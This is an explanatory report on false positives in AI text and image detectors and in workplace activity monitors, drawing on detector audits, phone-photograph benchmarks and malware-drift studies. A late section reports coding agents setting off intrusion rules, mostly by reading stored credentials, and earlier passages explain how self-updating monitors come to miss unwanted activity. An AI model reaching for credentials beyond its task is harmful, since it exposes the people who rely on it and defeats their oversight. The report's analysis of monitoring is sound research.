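In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own book, published in 2019. One detector reported 98.7% confidence that a passage was machine-generated. The book predates ChatGPT by three years, so this was almost certainly an error, and AI's influence on how people write can't have caused it. Predictability tests have trouble with published texts, as Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR, and this may have caused the error.

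A text that predates AI writing tools can prove that a detector made a mistake, but it can't show how people write now. Recent texts could reveal baseline drift, but when one is flagged, the writer's word is often the only evidence that the flag was wrong. Writers who used AI have a reason to deny it, so a denial alone does little to distinguish them from writers who didn't.

The number of disputed flags isn't enough to work out a detector's false positive rate, because some people who used AI also dispute them. Suppose an editor screens 1,000 submissions, 100 of them AI-generated, with a detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human submissions, or nine. If all nine human writers object and 30 of the 90 AI users do too, the editor receives 39 complaints. With a false positive rate of 3%, 27 human writers would object, and the total would still be 39 if only 12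 AI users did.

Even a single case can show how people act on a flag and how it harms the writer. Drafts, notes and edit history can also provide evidence that a detector can't, because they record how the text was written. They are especially useful where the rules permit some AI help, since they may show which words a tool changed and who supplied the ideas.

### Rules on permitted help

Many disputes will depend on what the rules mean by AI writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no agreed definition. One definition they quote covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include an essay whose commas were corrected by software. Another covers only content that a language model generated. A writer who used a grammar checker could therefore truthfully deny having used AI to write, even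 if a detector correctly reports signs of AI editing.

Huang and colleagues note that some conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model, and that many conferences and publishers require authors to disclose AI use. Two-label detectors flagged many lightly edited texts in APT-Eval, so they are poorly suited to enforcing a rule that permits polishing. Geng and Poibeau recommend treating a detector's result as a reference rather than as decisive, which seems right for any individual accusation.

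Some editors try to limit the damage by not accusing anyone. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks a suspect story should "end in rejection, not an accusation". The magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to close submissions temporarily because so many AI-generated stories were arriving. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings.

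This protects a writer's reputation but not their chance of publication. If Originality.ai made errors at the same rate as on Epoch AI's fiction passages, 1,100 human stories a month would produce about 107 false flags. Stories are usually longer than those 500-word passages, so the real rate could be lower. But writers who receive an ordinary rejection would have no reason to suspect a detector, so their cases would never appear among the disputes.

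The Authors Guild said in May 2026 that detectors create an atmosphere like that of "witch hunts". Since the flag, McGraw has avoided certain words and constructions, given up the em dash, and sometimes left out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human. This probably doesn't help much, because, as Callison-Burch explained, detectors rely on patterns across a whole piece, not on any one word or punctuation mark.

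## Audits of image detectors on phone photographs

A phone camera processes every picture by default, and its owner can switch off only some of that processing, whereas people can usually choose whether to write with AI. *Deepfakes* (Keuper and Keuper, 2025) cites an estimate that smartphones take over 90% of today's photographs. If the phone's processing leaves traces like those of an image generator, a detector could flag ordinary snapshots, even from people who have never opened an AI app.

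### How a phone computes a photograph

A phone's small lens and sensor collect little light, so each exposure contains a good deal of random noise. The phone makes up for this by computing the final picture, mostly on a chip called the image signal processor. Manufacturers publish few details and the order of the steps varies, but a typical sequence runs as follows:

1. The phone captures a burst of several frames in quick succession, sometimes with different exposure times.
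2. It aligns the frames and merges them. Noise varies randomly from frame to frame, so averaging eight frames of a still scene cuts it to about 35% (one divided by the square root of eight). Where something moved, the phone has to rely on fewer frames to avoid a ghost image.
3. It fills in missing colours and removes the remaining noise. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, so the phone estimates the other two values from neighbouring points. Denoising then smooths out variation that looks random, which can include real texture such as skin or grass.
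4. It adjusts colour and brightness, and sharpens the picture by raising the contrast along edges.
5. If the user zooms in further than the lens can, the phone enlarges part of the picture. Simple enlargement fills the gaps by blending neighbouring pixels, which looks soft. Learned zoom uses a neural network that has learned, from many pairs of small and large images, which fine details usually go with a coarse shape.

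Some of this processing resembles what an image generator does. Learned zoom enlarges a small picture, as many generators do, so it can leave similar regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A camera network trained only to minimise its average error per pixel tends to produce a blur, because a blur is the average of many plausible details. To get crisp pictures, developers can also reward output that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs, which is how one major family of image generators learns. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* that many camera networks share such objectives with generative models.

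Denoising could also confuse detectors by smoothing real photographs. Many generators compose a picture in compressed form and then turn it into pixels with part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Passing such a picture through the same autoencoder again changes it very little, and the detector AEROBLADE measures that change. But a smooth photograph also changes little, because it has little fine detail to lose. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) set AEROBLADE's threshold for a 5% false positive rate and tested it on slightly blurred real photographs. It flagged 48% in one collection, and 23% and 25% in two others.

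Pandey also trained new detectors on real photographs and their autoencoder copies. One flagged 29.8% of blurred photographs, but only 5.0% once the training data included blurred photographs labelled "real". In a related version, the same addition lowered the detection rate by 8.6 percentage points. The blur was artificial and the photographs didn't come from phones, so the figures can't be applied directly to phone denoising. But they suggest that a developer with the right real photographs could correct this kind of error, with some reduction in the detection rate.

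### Cameras that invent detail

Learned zoom and low-light enhancement can change what a picture depicts as well as how it looks. Masud and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Samsung, give several examples:

- On a distant licence plate, the letters R and M became A and N, and an 8 came to look like a B.
- A zoomed face had a different gaze, mouth and teeth. In another picture, brown eyes turned green.
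- A QR code photographed in the dark no longer scanned after a network had brightened it.
- In a line of distant text, "mail" became "mall".

The consequences could be serious if, for example, someone used the plate as evidence against a car's owner. Masud and colleagues nevertheless think most invented detail, such as crisper edges and texture, is harmless. They relied mainly on public enhancement models because images from inside a commercial phone's processor are hard to obtain. The examples show that such models can alter a picture's content, but not how often phones do it.

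The proposed remedy is to store enough information in the image file to undo the generative step. When the phone takes a picture, it briefly holds both the version before that step and the finished one. A small neural network learns to predict the difference between the two at each pixel, and the camera saves this 180-kilobyte network in the file. Anyone who later opens the file can run the network on the finished picture to recover a close approximation of the earlier version.

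Masud and colleagues compared this with a much larger network that was given only the finished picture. The two did almost equally well on ordinary zoomed pictures, but the small network was far more accurate on low-light pictures, because a brightened picture doesn't reveal how dark the original was. Fitting the small network took about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, and the researchers haven't yet run it on a phone.

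The recovered licence plate would be blurred because the lens never resolved the letters, but it couldn't incriminate the wrong driver the way a falsely sharp plate can. The method works only if manufacturers adopt it and the extra data stays in the file when people share it. It also reverses only the generative step, so a detector could still pick up any traces of burst merging and ordinary denoising.

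### Old photographs in the benchmarks

Keuper and Keuper argue that research on image detectors has focused on collecting new fakes and neglected real photographs. Of 15 data sets they surveyed, eight took real images from ImageNet (2009) and seven from LSUN (2015). Even LAION-5B, a 2022 collection of over five billion web images, contains few recent photographs. Its iPhone pictures were seven to eight years old on average, and hardly any were taken after 2021. Detectors trained on such collections have a baseline of real photographs that mostly predate neural processing in phones.

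Keuper and Keuper tested whether this matters by running detectors on 1,000 iPhone pictures from LAION-5B and a few dozen they took themselves. They photographed some scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in both good and poor light, because darkness triggers heavier processing. The table shows the share of pictures that each detector correctly classified as real.

| Detector | iPhone pictures from the web | iPhone 13 mini, good light | iPhone 13 mini, poor light | iPhone 15 Pro |
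|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 99% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DCT (frequency-based) | 88% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Fusing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GRAM | 92% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| LGRAD | 74% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| DIRE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keuper and Keuper highlight the frequency-based detector, whose accuracy halved in poor light. None of the other detectors got worse, and two improved. The groups were also very small. Scores of 89% and 22% are both possible in a group of at least nine pictures, and scores of 50% and 40% in a group of at least ten. With groups of nine and ten, the frequency-based detector's accuracy fell from nine out of nine in good light to five out of ten in poor light. If light made no difference, all five errors would still fall in the poor-light group by chance about 2% of the time, which is not very rare when several detectors are compared.

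The file format is another possible cause of the poor results on the iPhone 15 Pro. Keuper and Keuper describe their pictures as RAW, which lacks the usual JPEG compression, whereas the real images in all the benchmarks they examined are JPEGs. They also cite earlier work showing that detectors can learn to treat compression as a sign of a real image. A detector might therefore flag an iPhone picture because it lacks compression, regardless of how the phone processed it. The format can't explain the drop in poor light, but noise might, since darkness increases noise as well as processing. Keuper and Keuper call the tests a proof of concept and say that a definite answer needs a large study of modern phones.

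### What counts as a real photograph

Detector research has mostly treated an image as fake if an algorithm generated or altered it. Applied strictly, that rule would classify almost every phone photograph as fake. Keuper and Keuper propose asking instead whether someone altered the image with harmful intent. They admit that an image alone rarely reveals intent, and that they can't yet suggest which alterations to allow. They also say there may be no consistent definition of a fake image, in which case they would look to alternatives such as watermarks and signed records of how an image was made.

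Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) use a simpler definition in *LAION-Mobile*, their audit of detectors on phone photographs. An image is real if a camera captured a physical scene, however much the phone processed it, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. A night-mode photograph is therefore real, and a detector that flags it as fake is wrong.

This definition suits an audit of false accusations, because it matches what most people would mean if they denied having generated a picture. It is harder to apply to the altered licence plate, where a camera captured a real car but a generative model supplied some of the letters. By the standard of Masud and colleagues, only the version from before the generative step is authentic. Judged by intent, the plate isn't fake, although it could mislead a court. Such cases are probably a small share of phone pictures today, but they would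 become more common if manufacturers relied more on generative zoom.

### The LAION-Mobile audit

In September 2026, von Stryk and Keuper published an audit that tested the concern about phone photographs on a much larger scale. Janis Keuper co-wrote both the audit and the earlier argument.

The two researchers started from Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, and kept images larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that had EXIF data, the details a camera writes into an image file. From these, they selected images whose data named one of 36 phone manufacturers. After they removed duplicates and dead links and balanced the set across manufacturers, 1,035,208 images remained.

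Editing software can also write a phone's name into a file, so the researchers applied three more filters. One removed images whose captions suggested drawings, logos or documents, and another removed images with the tall shape typical of screenshots. The last removed files with no record of focal length, aperture, exposure time or light sensitivity. The filters discarded 99,809 images and left 935,399. Apple phones account for 68% of the remaining images and Samsung phones for 22.5%.

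They drew a random sample of 10,000 photographs, balanced by manufacturer, from this pool. About 8% of the links no longer worked, and 9,115 photographs received valid scores. Nobody individually confirmed that these were unedited. EXIF data can survive editing, so a few of the false positives may be pictures that someone had altered with AI.

The twelve detectors were eleven published ones and a variant of one of them, all as originally trained by their developers. To measure how well they detected modern AI images, von Stryk and Keuper used 10,000 images from a 2026 competition (described in Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). No detector had an AUC above 0.624. Five did better than guessing, two were indistinguishable from guessing, and five did worse, giving higher scores to real images than to AI ones. The AUCs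 reported in the published detectors' original papers ranged from 0.85 to 1.

A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain these results. On an older benchmark, von Stryk and Keuper checked 25 published results from three of the detectors and reproduced 18 of them to within 0.05.

The next table gives the share of phone photographs flagged at two thresholds. Each threshold is the score at which the share of real images flagged equals the share of AI images missed. The "old" threshold comes from a data set built around ProGAN, a generator from 2018, and the "new" one from the 2026 competition images.

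| Detector | AUC on modern AI images | Phone photographs flagged, old threshold | Phone photographs flagged, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| DIRE (738 photographs) | 0.500 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
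| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 44.6% | 83.1% |

Five detectors flagged less than 11% of the phone photographs at the old threshold and might have seemed safe to use, but they flagged between 17% and 91% at the new one. CNNDetection, the only detector below 20% at the new threshold, did worse than guessing on modern AI images. The detectors with high false positive rates also flagged most pictures in three smaller collections of photographs from controlled studies, so the problem isn't limited to web images.

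### Why UnivFD flagged 0.2% or 39.1%

UnivFD passes each image through CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions, and applies a simple classifier to the result. It gave each phone photograph the same score in both tests, but flagged about 18 of the 9,115 photographs with the old threshold and about 3,560 with the new one.

UnivFD separates ProGAN images from real ones almost perfectly, so its threshold can be high enough to flag hardly any real images while still catching nearly all the ProGAN ones. Most phone photographs score far below that threshold, but so do most modern AI images. Von Stryk and Keuper found that UnivFD detects practically none of these AI images at that threshold, so the 0.2% rate comes from a detector that passes almost everything.

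On the competition images, the scores of real and AI images overlap heavily, so a threshold low enough to stop missing nearly every AI image also flags many real photographs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 means that the false positive and false negative rates are equal at about 43%. The rule therefore accepts a false positive rate of roughly 43% on the competition's own real images, before anyone has tested a phone photograph.

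UnivFD's 39.1% is slightly below what the rule would produce on general web images, so it doesn't suggest that the detector has special trouble with phones. Several other detectors do seem to do worse on phone photographs. By the same estimate, RIGID-DINOv3 should flag about 41% of the competition's real images, but it flagged 63% of the phone photographs. For Effort, the figures are about 53% and 91%. Phone processing is one possible reason, though the two sets of photographs may also differ in size, compression and subject.

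A user worried about false accusations would choose a stricter threshold. UnivFD would catch 10.3% of the competition's AI images if it were allowed to flag only 5% of the real ones, and 2.9% if it were allowed to flag only 1%. No detector in the audit caught more than 13.5% at the 5% setting. Von Stryk and Keuper conclude that none of the twelve detectors is fit for use, and these low detection rates support that conclusion more strongly than the high false positive rates in the table.

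### Phones with heavier processing

If neural processing makes real photographs look generated, detectors should wrongly flag more photographs from phones that use more of it. Von Stryk and Keuper tested this by using manufacturers' specifications to group phone models by whether their neural processing was none, light or heavy. They compared the false positive rates for photographs from the "heavy" and "none" groups.

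Only two of the twelve detectors flagged the heavily processed photographs more often. Four flagged them significantly less often, and the other six showed no clear difference. The largest changes were decreases, contrary to the prediction. Tiny-LaDeDa's false positive rate was 49 percentage points lower on heavily processed photographs than on unprocessed ones, and AIDE's was 39 points lower. Both detectors' scores also fell steadily as the phones' release year rose from 2010 to 2020.

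Earlier tests by Keuper and Keuper show a similar pattern, which they didn't investigate. LGRAD classified 62% of web pictures from an iPhone 4 as real, and 83% of those from an iPhone 12 Pro. The corresponding figures were 91% and 98% for GRAM, and 85% and 89% for the frequency-based detector. CNNDetection and Fusing classified nearly all the pictures from both phones as real.

Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that Tiny-LaDeDa and AIDE misread noise as a trace of generation, so a phone that removes more noise causes fewer false flags. The same phone could cause more false flags from a detector that flags smoothness, as AEROBLADE does in Pandey's experiment. This would explain why the results differ so much between detectors. It also means that phone processing may raise false flags for some detectors and lower them for others.

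In the audit, light made little difference for ten of the twelve detectors, whose false positive rates varied by less than 8 percentage points between bright and dark scenes. AIDE's rate was 24.6 points higher in very low light, and NPR's was 12 points higher. The audit did not include the frequency-based detector from the small iPhone test, so that detector's drop in poor light remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

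The "heavy" group consists entirely of phones from 2018 to 2020, such as the iPhone XS and iPhone 12. This leaves a large gap in the comparison, because those phones mostly merged frames and removed noise, while current phones can synthesise texture. Of the 675,816 images in the pool from phones with a known release date, only 212 came from models released in 2021 or later. The underlying web collection dates from 2022 and people keep their phones for years, so even among photographs taken in 2021 or later, only 0.3% came from those models.

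The audit therefore can't settle what happens with current phones. Von Stryk and Keuper call their results a conservative lower bound on the problem, but this assumes that more processing leads to more false flags, and their comparison didn't find that. The evidence is mostly against the hypothesis for phones up to 2020, and the rate of false flags could be higher or lower for newer ones.

### Newer detectors and recent photographs

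Detectors can do much better than the highest AUC of 0.624 among those twelve. Gushchin and colleagues report that the winning team in the competition that supplied the modern images reached an AUC of 0.997 on unprocessed images and 0.972 on images with up to five distortions, such as blur, noise and compression. The team had trained on millions of images, including the competition's training set and the output of recent commercial generators. The competition's test images differed from the audit's, but the gap in AUC is much too large for that to be the main reason.

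In September 2026, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues published a harder test, *REALIS*. They matched real and AI images closely in content and quality, then distorted both. On the hardest set, the best specialised detector as released had an AUC of 0.550. Among detectors retrained on the new collection, UnivFD did best, with its AUC rising from 0.422 to 0.752. Most of the distortions imitate what happens to a picture after it leaves the camera. Neural compression, in which a network rebuilds the picture, is probably the closest to a phone's own processing, and it mainly raised false positives.

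Both collections take their real photographs from the web, so they probably include few from recent phones. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested photographs from phones as new as the iPhone 17 Pro and Galaxy S25, mixed with stock photographs. They attached a simple classifier to a large vision network that they left unchanged, and varied only the training images.

| Training set | Training images | Recent real photographs passed | AI images caught |
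|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| OpenFake | 50,000 | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Older images plus 5,000 modern photographs | 50,000 | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Selection from the previous set | 10,000 | 98.3% | 94.4% |

The same design wrongly flagged 70% of recent photographs when trained on one set and under 2% when trained on another. This is the best evidence so far that updating the baseline, here with only a few thousand modern photographs, can fix much of the problem for images. However, the training sets also differ in their AI images, so the modern photographs may not explain all of the improvement.

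The test also has weaknesses, including that some of the modern training photographs came from Pexels, a stock photography site that also supplied test photographs. Lee and colleagues describe over 11,000 phone pictures, but the counts in their device list add up to 1,093. Of those, 912 came from phones released in 2021 or later, which is still over four times as many as in the whole LAION-Mobile pool. The results combine phone and stock photographs, so the false positive rate for phone photographs alone could be higher than 1.7%. Even at 1.7%, a detector would falsely flag 17,000 of every million real photographs on a platform.

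### Paired captures

Paired captures could separate the effect of a phone's processing from other differences between new and old photographs, which none of these tests can do. An auditor would fix a phone to a tripod and save both the RAW data and the finished picture from the same exposure, so that scene, lens and light stayed the same. If the detector flagged only the finished picture in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the RAW version in 10, processing would have raised the false positive rate by five percentage points. Repeating the test with night mode or learned zoom switched on would show which steps caused the increase.

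The two versions would need the same size and compression, or the comparison could be badly misleading. In one of Pandey's tests, a detector scored 4.4 percentage points higher than another when the real photographs had been shrunk to the size of the AI images, but 9.7 points lower when they had been cropped to that size. RAW data also need some conversion before a detector can score them, so the auditor would be comparing heavily processed photographs with lightly processed ones rather than unprocessed ones.

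Von Stryk and Keuper plan to collect such pairs from current phones and make an AI-generated counterpart of each photograph, so that they can measure detection and false positives on the same scenes.

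## Activity monitors when staff begin to use AI

An activity monitor often compares a person with their own past behaviour, whereas text and image detectors compare each item with work by many other people. The monitor can therefore flag behaviour that would be ordinary for a colleague. Microsoft and other security companies call this kind of monitoring user and entity behaviour analytics.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes several ways to detect unusual activity. A monitor can flag anything a person never did during the learning period, such as using a new device or application, or working at an hour when they are almost never active. It can measure how many standard deviations a person's activity is from their average. It can also learn the usual order of events and flag unlikely sequences. These methods can catch an intruder who uses a valid account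 and legitimate tools, whom a search for known attack patterns would miss.

A developer who installs an AI coding agent could trigger all of these checks in the same week, because the application is new, the volume of changes rises and the agent runs commands in an unfamiliar order.

### Fixed and self-updating baselines

A fixed baseline describes how people worked during one learning period. If their habits change permanently, the extra alarms continue until someone replaces the baseline. This problem long predates AI assistants. *Comprehensive Security Framework for Global Threads Analysis* (2009) attributed most false alarms from such systems to changes in normal behaviour. In *METANOIA*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give new software and a changed work environment as common causes.

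*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulates such a change. Harmless behaviour shifted once, on day 5, 10 or 15, as it might after a merger or a move to new systems, while the attack stayed the same. More false alarms accumulated when the shift came earlier.

A self-updating baseline replaces old activity with new. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes one for log-ins that recalculates each person's baseline on a fixed schedule, for example daily, from a recent window such as the past 14 days. For someone with little history, it relies more on the baseline for people in a similar role. It leaves flagged events out of the baseline until someone resolves them, then adds back the harmless ones.

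With that precaution, how quickly a monitor adapts depends on how quickly people review its alarms. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), monitors for insider threats already produce far more false positives than analysts can review. If many staff started using AI at once, a backlog of alarms could keep their new habits out of the baseline just when false alarms were most frequent.

Once a self-updating monitor has learned the new habits, it stops raising alarms about them, whether or not the employer wanted them. Frequency alone doesn't show whether a change is welcome. Ying and colleagues point out that excluding malicious activity from the monitor's training data is a circular problem, because a monitor that could do so reliably would already have solved the detection problem. Self-updating models can also lose older patterns, so a person who returns to a former way of working may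 set off new alarms.

### How much programming activity has changed

Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to measure because software companies keep detailed records of code changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review, rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

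Other features that a monitor might track changed too. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so that measure shows no sign that the extra activity was a security problem.

The average rose from 22.9 to 49.3 among 246 developers active in both periods, so new staff with different habits don't explain the doubling. AI can't be credited with all of the increase, because the company had set a public target and developers chose when and how much to use the tools. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. But a rise can cross a monitor's threshold whatever its cause.

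Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Commits (individually recorded code changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete code as a person types. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

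The size of the rise depended heavily on what Demirer and colleagues counted. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software. A monitor that counts lines could therefore show a huge increase for a person whose finished output had grown far less.

### From a doubled workload to false alarms

Take an invented developer who makes four code changes a week on average. If the changes arrive independently at a steady rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k changes in a week is

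P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

where m is the weekly average. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at ten or more changes. With m = 4, the chances of zero to nine changes add up to 99.2%, so the alarm rate is 0.8%, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If the average doubles to eight, the rate rises to 28%, which is more than one false alarm a month.

The next table applies other increases to the same developer and threshold.

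| Change in the weekly average | New average | Weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.8% |
| Up 30% (as for releases on GitHub) | 5.2 | 4% |
| Doubled | 8 | 28% |
| Up 180% (as for commits on GitHub) | 11.2 | 68% |
| Tripled | 12 | 76% |

The last row is realistic for some people. He and colleagues found that the quarter of AI users who relied on it most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. With a fixed baseline, false alarms would therefore fall mostly on the heaviest AI users, even if everyone had permission to use it.

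Suppose the monitor instead recalculates the average from the previous four weeks and chooses the lowest threshold that should give an alarm rate of 1% or less. The next table shows what happens after the expected count suddenly doubles from four changes a week to eight. For simplicity, the example assumes that each past week's count exactly matched its expected count. The last column gives the chance of an alarm in a week when unwanted activity brings the expected total to 16.

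| Week after the doubling | Average in the baseline | Threshold | False alarm in an ordinary week | Alarm in an unwanted week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 28% | 96% |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 11% | 87% |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 6% | 81% |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 2% | 63% |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 0.8% | 53% |

Among 100 such developers, the self-updating monitor would raise about 48 false alarms over the five weeks, compared with 142 for the fixed one. By the fifth week, its false-alarm rate is back to what it was before the doubling, but it misses nearly half of the weeks with unwanted activity. It misses them even though its baseline contains no unwanted activity, because ordinary work now looks more like the activity it is meant to catch.

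Real code changes tend to come in bursts, so a company would probably need a higher threshold from the start. A doubling of output would then raise the alarm rate by a smaller factor. Habits can also change slowly. At He and colleagues' company, average output took ten months to approach double, so a monitor with a four-week window would have time to adjust and would raise few extra alarms. But heavy users' output had already jumped in the first month, so this would not apply to them.

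### How security classifiers decay

Researchers have measured the effects of drift on security software for years, mostly with malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues showed in *TESSERACT* (2018) that earlier tests had missed much of this drift because they mixed old and new programs in the training data. They retested two well-known classifiers using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of which were malicious. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malware caught, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

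When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested the two classifiers on apps from mixed dates, the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Labelling 1% of the new apps each month and retraining raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.46. For the better classifier, that was over half of the gain from labelling every new app.

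A much longer test had a similar result. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained classifiers on the first two years. The classifier that did best on held-out apps from the training period had an F1 score of 0.97 on those apps, 0.59 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.47 on apps from 2018–2025. Malware was scarce in some later years, which by itself lowers F1, but the share of malware the classifier missed also rose, from 2% to 51% and then 64%.

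These results are easy to misapply to staff monitoring. In Haque and colleagues' test, the false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Malware changed a great deal, partly because its developers try to avoid detection, while harmless apps probably stayed more consistent. When staff start using AI, their ordinary activity changes, so false alarms are the expected error.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *CAShift*, where they deliberately changed the normal activity. They recorded the low-level operations of web applications running on cloud servers, in simulated everyday use and during 20 kinds of attack. They trained monitors on normal logs from one set-up, built around version 6.2 of the publishing software WordPress, then tested them on logs from other set-ups. The table shows the results for DeepLog, a monitor that learns to predict the next event in a log and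 flags events to which it gave a low probability.

| Normal activity in the test | Share of flags that were real attacks | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as in training | 96% | 93% |
| WordPress 5.6 | 83% | 91% |
| WordPress 4.8 | 59% | 92% |
| Different software for running the servers' containers | 52% | 95% |

DeepLog caught about as many attacks as before but raised far more false alarms. If the tests contained equal numbers of normal and attack recordings, its false positive rate on WordPress 4.8 rose from about 4% to 64%. The test versions are older than the training version, so this measures the effect of a software change rather than the passage of time. The recordings also come from machines under simulated use, and their behavior may change more abruptly than people's.

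Yu and colleagues retrained two other monitors on some of the new logs. After a change in the container software, retraining raised one monitor's F1 score from 0.67 to as much as 0.94. But after a change of application, retraining the same monitor on only a tenth of the new logs, chosen by one particular method, cut its score from 0.93 to 0.57. Someone also had to label the logs first, because recent activity might include attacks.

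### Noticing drift without labels

The simplest warning sign is a rise in the number of alarms. In the Poisson example, a company monitoring 100 developers with the fixed baseline would go from about one alarm a week to 28 after everyone's output doubled. But a real attack may also cause a rise, so someone still has to investigate a sample of the alarms.

A monitor can also compare the scores of old and new items. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method that takes the estimated probability that each item is normal, then tests whether its distribution differs between old and new items. This could reveal a shift before many items cross the alarm threshold.

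Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three methods that work directly on the data. They sorted 23,190 malware samples by date and divided them into batches of 50. One method learns the region where most of an earlier batch lies and checks whether the ratio of outliers to other items changes in the next batch. Another checks whether the samples form clusters as distinct as before. The third tests statistically whether two batches come from the same distribution.

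They then compared never retraining the classifiers, retraining them at every batch, and retraining them only when one of these methods detected drift. Retraining on detection was much more accurate than never retraining. It was slightly less accurate than retraining at every batch, but required training fewer models. The result is encouraging, but the classifiers only distinguished between families of malware, and the retraining used correct labels. The experiment included no ordinary activity, so it can't show how many false alarms the approach would prevent.

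### Evidence on staff who use AI

No published study appears to have measured the false positive rate of an activity monitor with a learned baseline before and after staff began to use AI. The expected rise in false alarms is an inference from measured changes in programmers' output, the Poisson example and drift in other security systems.

The closest observation comes from *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) by the security company Sophos, which covers seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026. It found that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules for catching intruders. Rules about access to stored passwords and other credentials accounted for 56% of the cases in which Sophos's software blocked an agent's activity, counted per machine. One rule, more than five years old, looked for a way of formatting commands that attackers used to disguise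 them. Agents now produce similar commands in ordinary work, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

These were fixed rules written by specialists, so the findings don't show how a baseline learned from each person's history would respond. Sophos reports percentages of the alarms but no false positive rate, and calls the shift "not large yet". It also argues that some of the rules should keep blocking agents, because reading stored credentials is risky no matter who starts it. Accusing the employee of being an intruder because of such an alarm would be a mistake, but the alarm may still have correctly flagged risky activity.

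One way to reduce the confusion is to record an agent's actions separately from its user's. Exabeam, a security company, extended its monitoring to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that an organisation can't establish what normal AI activity looks like without seeing how employees use AI assistants. This is a vendor's case for its own product, and the article gives no measured error rates.

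Records like those of He and colleagues would allow a much better test. They give the month when each of 451 developers first used an AI tool, and they also cover 113 developers who never did. A researcher could run a fixed monitor and a self-updating one on the same history and compare how often each flagged the two groups before and after adoption.

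## Trials of new thresholds and of adapting to unlabelled data

A self-updating monitor adjusts to new habits by learning from recent activity. Developers can update a detector of AI text or images in similar ways. They can set a new threshold from recent human work without retraining the detector, or use test-time adaptation, which retrains it on the unlabelled items it receives in use.

### Ranking a text among known human texts

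Conformal calibration sets a threshold by rank. The developer scores n calibration texts known to be human. A new text with score s then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score s or higher) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the text if p is no higher than the chosen false positive rate, so the chance that it flags a new human text is at most that rate. This guarantee holds for any detector, even a poor one, and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. It requires only that the new human text and the calibration texts be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. Texts drawn at random from the same collection meet this condition.

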